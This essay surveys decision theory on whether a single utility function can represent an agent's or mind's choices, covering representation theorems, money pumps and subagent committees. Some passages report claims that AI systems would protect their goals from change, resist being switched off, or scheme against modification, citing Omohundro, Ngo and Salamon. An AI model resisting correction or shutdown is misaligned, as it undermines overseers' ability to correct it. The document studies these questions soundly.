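# Can One Utility Function Represent a Whole Agent or Mind?

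## What it means to represent an agent by one utility function

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists use these functions to describe agents such as shoppers, firms, animals and computer programs. In the standard model, the agent picks the option with the highest average utility, with each possible result weighted by its probability. The model suits small problems best, such as a choice between two bets. It is much less settled whether one function could cover all of an agent's choices.

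The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) includes an example from Jean-Paul Sartre in which a man must decide whether to stay with his ailing mother or join the Free French. He cares about both. The two aims may have places on a single scale, with his only difficulty being how to read it, or there may be no such scale, and he will choose without ever having found that one aim outweighs the other. Decision theorists have specified precisely what his preferences would have to be like for the single scale to exist.

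### From preferences to numbers

The account starts with the agent's comparisons, where A ≽ B means that the agent finds A at least as good as B. The agent strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B but not B ≽ A. It is indifferent between them, written A ~ B, when both A ≽ B and B ≽ A.

If an agent has finitely many options, can compare any two of them, and its comparisons never run in a circle, then the options can be ranked from worst to best, perhaps with ties. Assigning higher numbers to better options and equal numbers to tied ones gives an ordinal utility function. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2, 3 represents the same preferences as 1, 2, 300.

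Ordinal utilities can't rank gambles by their averages, because those averages have no fixed meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example in which one gamble offers even chances of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another offers even chances of outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the order of the four outcomes but raises the second gamble's average to 5, which makes the second gamble look better.

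What gambles call for is a cardinal utility function, one in which the sizes of the gaps between outcomes mean something. With such a function u in hand, the expected utility of a lottery L that yields outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ is

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

An expected utility maximiser is an agent that always picks the option for which this sum is highest.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

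In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern identified four conditions, or axioms, that determine which preferences over lotteries fit this formula. Below, pA + (1−p)C stands for a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. The capital letters can themselves stand for lotteries.

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. For all A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
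- Transitivity: if the agent finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then it finds A at least as good as C. If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. If A ≽ B ≽ C, there is a p between 0 and 1 such that B ~ pA + (1−p)C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, never changes which is preferred. For every C and every p above 0 and up to 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C.

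By the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent ranks all lotteries by their expected utility under u. This function is unique up to scale and zero point, so the functions that represent the same preferences are exactly those of the form a·u + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number. Temperature is the usual comparison, since Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and degree sizes but measure the same thing.

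We can build an agent's utility function by asking it to choose between lotteries. Suppose someone ranks three holidays, with Cardiff (A) best, Bangkok (B) in the middle and Amsterdam (C) worst. We can set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0 because the scale and zero point are arbitrary. We then offer a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two, and vary the odds until the person is indifferent. If that happens at a 70% chance of Cardiff and a 30% chance of Amsterdam, then u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The function 4u + 1 represents the same preferences, with Cardiff at 5, Bangkok at 3.8 and Amsterdam at 1.

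It is worth seeing why the axioms make this work. Add a fourth holiday, D, which the person finds exactly as good as a 20% chance of Cardiff and an 80% chance of Amsterdam, so that u(D) = 0.2. Now consider a coin toss between B and D. By independence, one can replace B with its equivalent lottery, and D with its own, without making the whole any better or worse. What is left is a lottery with only Cardiff and Amsterdam as prizes, and the chance of Cardiff is half of 0.7 plus half of 0.2, or 0.45. That is also the expected utility of the toss. Any lottery, however complicated, boils down in this way to some chance of the best outcome against the worst, and the agent prefers the higher chance. (The argument also assumes that the agent treats a lottery over lotteries as the simple lottery with the same final odds.)

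A few answers therefore determine many further choices. For example, the same person must prefer Bangkok for certain, with a utility of 0.7, to a coin toss between Cardiff and D, with an expected utility of 0.6. These implied preferences give the theory content, but they can turn out to be wrong.

Each axiom has critics. Many people feel that no odds would make them risk their lives for $10, which conflicts with continuity. Yet the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which is a gamble of this kind. The objection to independence is stronger. It comes from a puzzle that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, given here with the encyclopedia's figures. People first choose between $2,400 for certain and a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain money. They then choose between a 34% chance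 of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many take the second. No utility function fits both choices, because the first implies that 0.34u($2,400) is greater than 0.33u($2,500) + 0.01u($0) and the second implies that it is smaller. The people who choose this way do not seem obviously foolish, since missing out on a certain gain may hurt more than missing out on an unlikely one.

Even when the theorem applies, a utility function's scale and zero point are arbitrary. Two people can therefore have identical functions over the three holidays while one would love to go to Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option. The theorem doesn't justify adding one person's utilities to another's, so anyone who wants to combine several utility functions into one needs some other basis for weighing their units against each other.

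### Savage's extension

Unlike lotteries, most decisions don't come with stated probabilities. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences. The options in his theory are acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. For instance, going out without an umbrella leads to a very comfortable stroll if it stays dry and a miserable wet one if it rains.

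We can infer which of two events an agent thinks more likely by letting her choose which one to bet on for the same prize. If she prefers to bet that a coin will land heads rather than tails, she presumably thinks heads more likely. Savage's axioms include counterparts of the ones above, a condition that the size of the prize doesn't affect such comparisons, and a technical condition that in effect supplies events of arbitrarily small probability. When an agent's preferences satisfy all the axioms, there is exactly one probability function P and, up to scale and zero point, one utility function u such that the agent ranks each act f by the sum of u(f(s))·P(s) over the states s.

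Savage's theory requires an agent to have a very large set of preferences. The agent must rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including "acts" that nobody could perform, such as one that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's alternative theory has no such acts. But the corresponding theorem, which the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved, is weaker because the same preferences may fit two probability functions that disagree about which events are more likely.

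### Indifference and the lack of a preference

The man with the ailing mother may be unable to choose without being indifferent, so we can't assume that both options should get the same number. If he were indifferent, a slight improvement to one option, such as raising the soldier's pay, would settle his choice, and it plainly need not.

He compares joining up (A), joining up with better pay (A⁺), and staying home (B). He prefers A⁺ to A, but he is as stuck between A⁺ and B as he was between A and B. If being stuck were indifference, a utility function would need u(A) = u(B) = u(A⁺) and also u(A⁺) > u(A), which is impossible. The alternative is that his preferences are incomplete, meaning that neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds. Some philosophers instead hold that a ranking always exists, so his preferences are complete, but he cannot work out what the ranking is. His hesitation alone cannot show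 which account is right.

Whether a person's preferences are complete depends on what a preference is. Many economists use the word for a disposition to choose. On that usage completeness is almost guaranteed, since a person deciding whether to go or stay will do one or the other. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that one thing is better than another, and a person may not have made such a judgement. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, draws the same contrast between revealed and psychological preference, and quotes the economist Robert Aumann's view that completeness is "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, both as a description of people and as a standard for them.

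Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) develops a parallel to the von Neumann-Morgenstern theory that doesn't assume completeness. A utility function still exists. If the agent prefers A to B, then A has the higher expected utility, but a higher expected utility no longer implies a preference. Many functions meet this condition, and they differ by more than scale and zero point, so the agent's utilities no longer lie on a single scale. Where the agent has a gap between A and B, some of these functions rank A higher and others rank B higher. Most decision theorists, following Jeffrey, hold that rationality permits gaps, provided that the agent could fill them in without breaking the other rules.

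### Fit, mechanism and norm

People who say that an agent "has" a utility function may mean any of three things, and they often switch between these meanings within an argument.

People who say that one utility function represents an agent may mean only that the function fits the agent's behaviour. This is an as-if representation, which is all that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem concerns. Such a fit can be easy to achieve, however. *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Meacham and Weisberg, 2011) points out that many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. The saving is $10 either way, so the pattern looks like a failure to maximise utility. One can make a utility function fit by supposing that the shopper enjoys a bargain for its own sake. But with enough freedom to redescribe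 outcomes, one can make a function fit any behaviour, and utility is then merely whatever remains of preference after belief is factored out. A claim of fit has content only if the person making it has already settled what counts as the same outcome.

A stronger claim is that something inside the agent represents these utilities and uses them to work out what to do. No theorem about preferences can establish that. Meacham and Weisberg point out that representing a bank machine as a tireless human teller does not make it one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, an expected utility maximiser, takes a blow to the head that gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences, meaning his dispositions to act, unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger but still acts to keep her safe. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem still assigns him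 his old utilities, even though they no longer describe his desires.

It may well be true that no such mind could exist, but that claim rests on an assumption about psychology that the theorem does not supply. The draft paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* makes the related point that several variants of expected utility theory determine the same preferences without all being psychologically equivalent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* grants most of this but holds that, where the fit is good, real beliefs and desires still best explain it. That seems a fair default for people, whom we already describe in terms of belief and desire, but a much weaker one for a system whose internal workings may be nothing like ours.

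Another claim is that a rational agent ought to maximise expected utility, whether or not any actual agent does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* notes that classical economists often used the theory to describe how people decide, but philosophers mostly treat it as a standard for how people should decide. One can defend the standard by arguing for the formula directly, for instance on the ground that maximisers do better in the long run. One can also argue for the axioms and then use the theorem to show that an agent who satisfies them can be represented as maximising expected utility.

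Meacham and Weisberg doubt that the second route establishes as much as it seems to. If "utility" just means the numbers that the theorem assigns, then every agent with utilities maximises them automatically, so there is no point in recommending that it do so. If utilities are real strengths of desire, then an agent can satisfy all the axioms and still act against what it wants, as the injured Holmes does. The axioms may still be good advice, but the argument for them has to come from outside the theorem.

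An agent can meet any one of these descriptions without meeting the others. After the blow, Holmes fits a utility function that he does not use. A dieter might weigh everything correctly and still eat the cake. Someone who chooses as Allais's subjects did may be breaking a rule they should still follow.

### What "global" adds

A global utility function accounts for an agent's choices in every situation and at every time. Expected utility theory began with decisions about money, and later authors extended it to other kinds of outcomes. Most authors now define an outcome to include everything about the agent's situation that matters to the agent. Strictly, that means the entire world the agent ends up in, though they often leave out whatever a decision will not affect. The modern theory is therefore global in principle with respect to outcomes, but in practice people fit a utility function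 to only one domain, such as investments.

Merging utility functions from different domains requires preferences that cross those domains. Suppose a woman has one well-behaved function, v, over investment portfolios and another, w, over careers, each with its own arbitrary scale and zero point. To merge them, one must put careers on the portfolio scale as a·w + b. Only her preferences between portfolios and careers can fix a and b, and two exact points of indifference would be enough. If she has no such preferences, many values of a and b fit her equally well, and no single global function is hers. Completeness therefore matters much more to the global claim than to the local one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, it is plausible that an agent can compare any two portfolios, and much less plausible that the agent can compare two more people learning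 to read with two more people living to sixty.

Preferences that change over time pose a separate difficulty. The axioms govern one set of preferences, so an agent can satisfy all four on Monday and again on Friday with a different ranking. The dieter who resists cake in the morning and eats it at night may be such a case. Including the hour, or the craving, in the description of the outcome would recover a single function, but this has the same drawback as redescribing the outcomes in the bargain-hunter's case.

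Some theorists expect any sufficiently competent agent to end up with one global utility function, because an agent without one risks falling for a money pump, a series of trades that each seem acceptable to the agent but together are certain to leave it worse off. Others model a mind as a committee of subagents, parts with their own goals, and accept that the mind's preferences will be incomplete as a result. A related view also treats the mind as a group of subagents, but drops the independence axiom to be fair to its members. Some theorists find agents within agents at every scale, and others think the number of agents in a system depends on the level of description one picks.

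## The case that a competent agent has one utility function

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), imagines a scholar in 1955 comparing three job contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. He prefers A to B and B to C, because each higher title seems worth a $500 pay cut. But he prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in pay outweighs the difference in title. The dean has already given him A and charges $20 for each swap.

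| Trade | He gives up | He gets | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $20 |
| 2 | C | B | $40 |
| 3 | B | A | $60 |

He now holds the contract he started with and has $60 less, and the dean can begin again. No utility function fits his preferences, because it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). If he had a utility function, one of the contracts would rank highest, and he would stop paying once he held it.

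The pump works only if the scholar will give up something for each swap. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, so a small enough fee won't cancel the preference. The fee can be money, time, or anything else the scholar would rather keep.

A scholar who knows the dean's whole plan can avoid this trap by reasoning backwards. Suppose only the last trade carries a fee, and write A⁻ for contract A minus the fee. At the last trade he would swap B for A⁻, so accepting the second trade would leave him with A⁻. He likes A⁻ less than C, so he makes the first trade, refuses the second, and keeps C without paying a fee.

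Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, showed that foresight does not always save him. In the pump that Gustafsson's book describes, the scholar holds A and hears up to three offers, and the dealing ends as soon as he accepts one:

1. Pay a small fee and keep A, which leaves him with A⁻.
2. Swap A for B, free of charge.
3. Swap A for C, free of charge.

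If he reached the last offer he would take it, because he prefers C to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore get him C, and he prefers B, so he would accept the second. Refusing the first would then get him B, and he prefers A⁻, so he accepts the first. He pays at once for a contract that he could have kept for nothing by refusing every offer. Each step is sensible given his preferences, which is why Gustafsson blames the preferences. If the scholar would still rank the contracts this way when slightly poorer, he can lose more than $1,000,000 over a longer series of offers.

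Ruling out circular preferences isn't enough to establish expected utility, which also needs the other axioms. Gustafsson offers money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity he offers only an argument that is close to a money pump. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), gives a simple pump for independence based on a version of Allais's puzzle. Someone prefers $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. A coin toss will decide whether this person gets to play, and a switch, initially set to the certain million, determines which prize is on offer. Before the toss, the person pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If they get to play, they can again have the million for certain, so they pay another penny to move the switch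 back. If they don't, they have spent the first penny for nothing. Either way, they would have been better off leaving the switch alone.

Theorists who model minds as committees dispute the money-pump arguments for completeness, and those who want a group to be fair to its members dispute the money-pump arguments for independence.

Gustafsson's conclusion is about what rational preferences are like. His argument requires the money pumps to be possible, but he does not claim that anyone is likely to meet such a dean. To predict that capable agents will have a utility function, one must also show that inconsistency leaves them worse off in ordinary life.

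### Waste without a swindler

An agent with circular preferences can waste resources. In an example from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, someone prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose, and so spends a lot of time in taxis. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an entry on a site of mathematical explanations, makes the general claim that if no "consistent global preference ordering" fits an agent's behaviour, the agent must be following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other available strategy never does worse and sometimes does better.

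Yudkowsky's hospital example shows how a single scale can come out of this. An administrator called Robert has $100 million to spend and wants only to save as many lives as he can. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and will save three lives. A liver transplant for a five-year-old costs $1 million and will save one. Training nurses to insert central lines hygienically costs $10,000 and should save a hundred. If Robert pays for the transplant but turns down the dialysis machine, he could swap one for the other, save two more people and have $900,000 left over. When no such swap remains, his choices will look as if he had put one price on a life and bought everything cheaper. (Very large items can spoil the pattern, because he may not have enough money left for a good one.)

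He need not have any such price in mind. It is an as-if representation of his choices, and it can be slightly imprecise. If he accepts everything below $500,000 a life and rejects everything above $600,000, with nothing on offer in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 fit his choices equally well.

The argument also works for an agent that wants several things. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples and gained nothing, however much she likes oranges. She lost them by trading at inconsistent rates. If an agent's trades fit no consistent set of rates, it could have rearranged them to end up with more of one thing and no less of any other.

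This is the best argument for a global utility function over several local ones. The woman with one utility function for investments and another for careers spends time and money on both, so she is trading one off against the other even if she has never compared them. If the rates at which she trades them vary, she will end up with less of something for no gain. Yudkowsky grants that his examples aren't proofs. For proofs, he refers to results such as the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, by which any rule for acting on observations either matches Bayesian updating from some prior or is dominated by a rule that does.

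### Whether the waste would disappear

An agent can be wasteful for a long time, so the argument also needs some process that removes waste. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Katja Grace, 2021) describes three such processes. The agent may notice the problem and change its own preferences, its makers may change them, or it may lose out to more consistent rivals. Omohundro argued in 2008 that an AI system would correct its own preferences, reducing its goals to a utility function that it would then protect from change. A program that can edit its own code is much better placed to do this than a person is.

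Yudkowsky's version is more cautious. Perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, so even a very capable machine may sometimes act on circular preferences. But if we are less capable than the machine, we won't be able to spot them, and its preferences will look consistent to us.

The evidence on how strong these pressures are is mixed. Grace points out that they have not made humans consistent over hundreds of thousands of years, and that people still choose as Allais's subjects did. Company boards can be inconsistent too. Suppose three directors rank three plans, from best to worst, as X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. Each director is consistent, but by majority vote the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Many boards still decide by majority vote, even though companies face fierce competition. Presumably these circular preferences rarely do them much harm, or voting has benefits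 that outweigh it.

Consistency also gives only narrow protection. Most people who get the better of someone in a deal do so by knowing more or having more power, and consistent preferences don't help against that. An agent with limited computing power might do better to use it to learn about the world than to check its preferences for circles. It is unclear, too, whether an inconsistent agent should want to become consistent. The scholar can break his circle only by giving up a preference he actually has, and Grace doubts that there is always a right way to choose which one.

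So the selection argument supports the prediction that capable agents will tend to be consistent where inconsistency would harm them enough, and often enough, to be worth fixing. That might cover most of what a trading firm does with its money, but it is much weaker than the claim that an agent has one utility function for every situation and at every time.

### Goals that grow more systematic

Someone could avoid waste without having simple goals, by caring about a thousand unrelated things and trading them all off at steady rates. But the AI researcher Richard Ngo has argued that intelligence also tends to make goals simpler. *Coalitional agency* (2024) restates his argument that AIs' goals will become more systematic as the AIs become more intelligent. At the extreme, an AI would care only about making as much as possible of one thing, which might seem pointless to us.

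People do something similar when they think about ethics. They notice that their judgements about particular cases conflict, look for a principle that accounts for most of them, and give up some of those that don't fit. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?* (2023), asks why anyone who doesn't believe in moral facts should do this. A neat principle may be a better guide to moral facts than a collection of intuitions, if such facts exist. If they don't, it is harder to say what a person gains by giving up something they care about to make their values neater. An AI with many goals would face the same question, and intelligence alone wouldn't settle it.

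Ngo also sees opposing forces. Humans may try to stop an AI's goals from changing, and the AI may try too, since an agent that drops a goal is less likely to achieve it. But goals are hard to keep fixed while everything else in a mind changes. Ngo's example is a medieval believer whose highest goal is to get his soul into heaven, and who later concludes that there are no souls and no heaven. He could drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps into avoiding torture while he is alive. To keep it unchanged, he would have to act on increasingly contorted suppositions about what he should do if God existed after all.

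Ngo therefore expects a compromise between keeping old goals and systematising them. On this view, an agent ends up with a single simple goal when its urge to systematise overpowers all its other goals, which is one of many possible outcomes and a rather extreme one.

### Does a utility function predict anything?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has objected that having a utility function implies nothing about how an agent will behave, because one can find a utility function for any behaviour at all. Take any policy π, meaning a rule that gives an action for every history the agent could find itself in. Now define a utility function over complete histories h:

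U(h) = 1 if every action the agent takes in h is the one π prescribes, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π produces a history with utility 1 no matter how the world responds. Its expected utility is therefore 1, and no policy can score higher. So the agent maximises expected utility, whatever π is.

Grace illustrates the point with a creature that twitches on the ground, which maximises the function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches. The scholar also maximises a utility function, one that gives 1 to histories in which he pays the dean every time. Nobody can write such a function down without already knowing what the agent will do, so it is useless for prediction. The bargain-hunter's case raised the same problem on a small scale, but here it applies to all possible behaviour. If even the twitching creature counts as an expected utility maximiser, then learning that an AI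 is one gives us no reason to expect it to pursue goals, let alone gather resources or resist being switched off.

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), Ronny Fernandez accepts that the argument is technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between consistent preferences and goal-directed behaviour. One way to restore the connection is to limit what the utility function can depend on. Suppose the scholar's utility depends only on which contract he ends up with and how much money he has, and that more money is always better. Then no utility function fits his trades with the dean, because he ends up with the same contract he started with and $60 less. His behaviour can therefore refute the claim that he has a utility function of this kind.

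We also learn something real about an agent when a short utility function predicts what it does across many new situations. "Win as many chess games as possible" is a short description that predicts a huge number of moves, including moves in positions nobody has seen before. The twitching creature's function, by contrast, is as long as the list of its twitches.

The money-pump arguments, however, assume both restrictions without justifying them. Yudkowsky stipulates that Robert cares only about lives and that Alice wants more fruit of each kind, and he says explicitly that the argument starts after one has said what the agent wants. If Alice enjoys swapping fruit, her three trades may have been worth making.

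Gustafsson's rule for this is to treat two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Suppose someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences are no longer circular if staying at home instead of mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home instead of visiting Rome. Gustafsson thinks it may be, because turning down the mountains could make the person a coward, and it is reasonable to care about that. He does not think it reasonable to care merely that one could have had A for free, so the scholar can't use that to escape. The rule is sensible, but it depends on a judgement about what is worth caring about, which an artificial agent might not share.

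Grace's answer to Shah is more promising. She agrees that any behaviour could be consistent, but she cares about which behaviour consistency makes more likely, and that depends on what is going on inside the agent. She imagines an assistant program that signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then takes $1 off in return for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership with classes he can't attend. Some strange utility function fits all these choices. But if the program is in fact motivated to get its user a membership, to get him a better one and to save money, and it weights these aims differently from one choice to the next, then it is failing by its own standards and has a reason to change.

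When an agent with inconsistent preferences changes, Grace expects it to end up close to where it began. A creature that treats a red ball as worth anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a rate of about twelve, rather than develop a passion for one exact sequence of trades. She calls this a guess, but it seems a good one. Training can push the same way, since a system rewarded for later results tends to lose habits that interfere with them.

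These replies answer the charge of triviality, but they rely on information about an agent's motives or how someone trained it, which the theorems don't provide. If an agent cares about a few features of outcomes and spends shared resources on all of them, it is under pressure to act as if it had one utility function, but whether a given agent meets those conditions is a separate question.

### Whether other kinds of mind could be stable

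Even an agent with ordinary goals might not settle into this form. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, raised this possibility in December 2024 in *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options*. She uses "VNM-agent", after von Neumann and Morgenstern, for an expected utility maximiser whose utility function never changes. She asks whether nearly every mind would become one if it were clever enough, or whether this is only one of several forms a mind could grow into and keep.

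Part of her case is that the theorems rest on idealisations, like physics problems with frictionless planes. They assume that an agent can choose anything without affecting who is in charge. But a ruler who makes unpopular choices may lose power, and a dieter who is too strict may lose control of himself. Control can also be expensive. A company that hires brilliant young scientists for their creativity must pay much more if it also wants to be sure they never disrupt its plans. An agent can sometimes get more of what it wants by becoming a different sort of agent, for instance by adopting ethical principles that its potential friends want it to follow.

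Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop a version of this last point for AI. An advanced system might change its own utility function to become better at bargaining, making promises or resisting blackmail, and in a very competitive environment such systems might converge on nearly the same function. This supports Salamon's doubt that the function would stay fixed, but it is weaker evidence that the system would have no utility function at any given moment.

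Salamon also suspects that minds come to resemble the models they believe in. Some people who learned the mathematics of expected utility began to act on it, and they might have imitated another theory if they had found it first. Language models sometimes scheme to prevent changes to themselves, and she wonders whether they are discovering something any clever mind would discover or copying people's predictions about them.

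Salamon suggests an economy as an alternative. An economy breaks the independence axiom, and it has no fixed utility function because people with different aims keep gaining and losing money and influence. Yet economies become steadily better at getting things done. She calls this only a possible example, because she knows of no theory of how an economy protects itself from invaders, thieves or people who would take over its central bank. But she also knows of no theory of how a VNM-agent would stop parts of its own mind from acquiring new goals and taking over. The comparison seems fair, because arguments for a single utility function usually assume that the agent will stay intact, and an economy shouldn't have to meet a higher standard.

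Several people disagreed with her in the comments. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site where the post appeared, thinks she reads too much into the theory. He thinks the test is roughly whether the agent would fall for a money pump, and that passing it requires no particular design of mind. An agent could care how its own mind runs and still pass, but its utility function would then be very complicated, and no one, including the agent, could write it down.

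The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that this is circular unless one says what the agent cares about. If it cares only about the state of the world in the distant future, then the arguments show that it should maximise expected utility. If it also cares about how it acts, it can acknowledge that it is losing money and still want to act that way. Habryka's very complicated function brings back Shah's problem, because a function that may depend on anything rules out no behaviour.

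Byrnes would rather ask how much an agent cares about the future than talk about VNM-agents. He thinks any intelligent mind must care about the future somewhat, since one that didn't would just move mechanically. But it can also care about following norms or being helpful, and he sees no good argument that concern for the future would displace these as the mind became more intelligent. An agent that wants to be honest has a reason not to turn itself into one that doesn't.

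He does see a danger in competition, because agents that care only about the distant future will, other things being equal, have more influence over it than agents that divide their efforts. Salamon is not sure that such agents will therefore become more and more common. An agent whose only goal is to map one branch of mathematics might need results from many other branches. Constant supervision takes a lot of effort, so the agent might do best to create researchers who love mathematics in general and then leave them alone, which would fill the world with minds unlike its own if it succeeded.

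Another commenter expected one elegant theory to replace expected utility, rather than several equally good ones. Salamon replied with examples from biology, where eyes, sonar and a sense of smell all persist even though their functions partly overlap. Her examples show that selection can preserve several solutions, but nobody has yet described a rival form of mind precisely enough to check whether it would last.

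## The view that an agent is a committee with incomplete preferences

The committee comes closest to a precisely described alternative to a mind with one utility function. *Why Subagents?* (2019), by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, begins with a person choosing pizza. She prefers either pepperoni or mushroom to plain cheese, and both toppings together to either one alone. But she won't swap pepperoni for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni.

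This isn't indifference, because an indifferent person would swap back and forth as long as it cost nothing. Her choices look like those of a committee with two members. One wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. The committee accepts a swap only if it makes at least one member better off and neither worse off. With the pepperoni lover's utility first, the four pizzas are:

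cheese (0, 0), pepperoni (1, 0), mushroom (0, 1), both toppings (1, 1).

If the committee has cheese pizza, it will accept any of the others. Once it has pepperoni or mushroom, it will accept only the pizza with both. So if it starts with cheese and someone offers it pepperoni and mushroom one at a time, it ends up with whichever came first.

No series of trades can exploit this committee. A money pump would have to leave at least one member worse off than at the start, and the committee accepts only swaps that leave every member at least as well off as before.

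We could still assign each pizza a number, such as 0 for cheese, 1 for pepperoni, 2 for mushroom and 3 for both, so that the number rises whenever she makes a swap she wants. But exchanging the 1 and the 2 would work equally well, and either version suggests a preference between pepperoni and mushroom that she doesn't have.

According to Wentworth, a committee of this kind can represent any preferences that don't run in a circle, if there are finitely many options. The order dimension of a set of preferences is the smallest number of members needed to represent them. It is 1 for a complete ranking and 2 for the pizza preferences. With infinitely many options, the committee may need infinitely many members.

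Wentworth also uses committees to explain preferences that depend on the past. His example is a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. To make these preferences consistent, he treats "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia" as different states. The traveller can't move from one to the other and so has no preference between them. A financial market has hidden states too. Its purchases depend on how wealth is spread among its traders, who will never spontaneously redistribute it. A market can therefore be very hard to exploit even without a utility function.

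Splitting states has the same danger as redescribing outcomes. With enough states, even the scholar who keeps paying the dean counts as having no circular preferences. The method is informative only when we could in principle observe the hidden variable, as we can with traders' wealth.

### A set of utility functions in place of one

Wentworth's argument covers only choices between outcomes that are certain, and he left uncertainty as an open problem. Economists had already developed much of the theory for lotteries. In Aumann's 1962 theory, one utility function respects every preference the agent has but can't show which pairs of options the agent leaves unranked. (Aumann published a correction in 1964 because one of the theorems needed stronger conditions.) Later economists represented the preferences exactly by using a set of utility functions.

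Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, state the result, which they credit to Shapley and Baucells (1998) and to Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004). It keeps transitivity, independence and a slightly stronger form of continuity. In place of completeness it asks only that every lottery be at least as good as itself. Preferences over lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes satisfy these conditions if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that

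p ≽ q if and only if the expected utility of p is at least that of q under every u in U.

The agent's preferences are complete only when a single function would do the work of the whole set.

Sartre's young man might have two functions, one for each of his aims:

| | Join up (A) | Join up with better pay (A⁺) | Stay home (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Mother | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

Both functions rank A⁺ above A, but one ranks B above both and the other ranks it below both, so the pay rise doesn't give him a preference between A⁺ and B. He can still rank some lotteries. He prefers a coin toss between A⁺ and B to one between A and B, because the first has an expected utility of 0.55 under both functions and the second has 0.5 under both.

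Oddly, a committee that ranks lotteries this way can accept a gamble even though it would turn down either of the prizes. Suppose one member cares only about apples and the other only about oranges, and they have one of each. They won't swap these for three apples, because the orange lover would veto it, or for three oranges, because the apple lover would. But they will swap them for a coin toss between three apples and three oranges, since each member then gets one and a half of the fruit they like on average.

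Lederman thinks preferences shouldn't work like this. His axiom of Negative Dominance requires that anyone who prefers one lottery to another also prefer some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. He proves that incomplete preferences over a rich enough range of outcomes can't satisfy both this axiom and independence, and he takes that as a reason to look for a theory without independence. One might answer that each member expects to gain from the toss, but that seems a better reason for two people to accept it than for a single person who can't say whether apples or oranges matter more.

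### Who the members are

More than one committee can fit an agent's choices. The pizza choices also fit a committee whose two members like both toppings, but one prefers pepperoni and the other prefers mushrooms. This committee accepts and refuses the same swaps as the first.

Choices between lotteries narrow down the possible committees, but not to one list of members. We could add a third function for Sartre's young man, the average of his other two, with values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. The average agrees whenever the first two do, so adding it doesn't change his preferences. Multiplying all the "mother" utilities by a hundred doesn't change them either. According to Danan and colleagues, his preferences fix roughly the collection of all functions that we can build by adding the members together in positive proportions and adding constants. We therefore can't learn from his choices how many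 members he has, or how strongly one of them feels compared with another.

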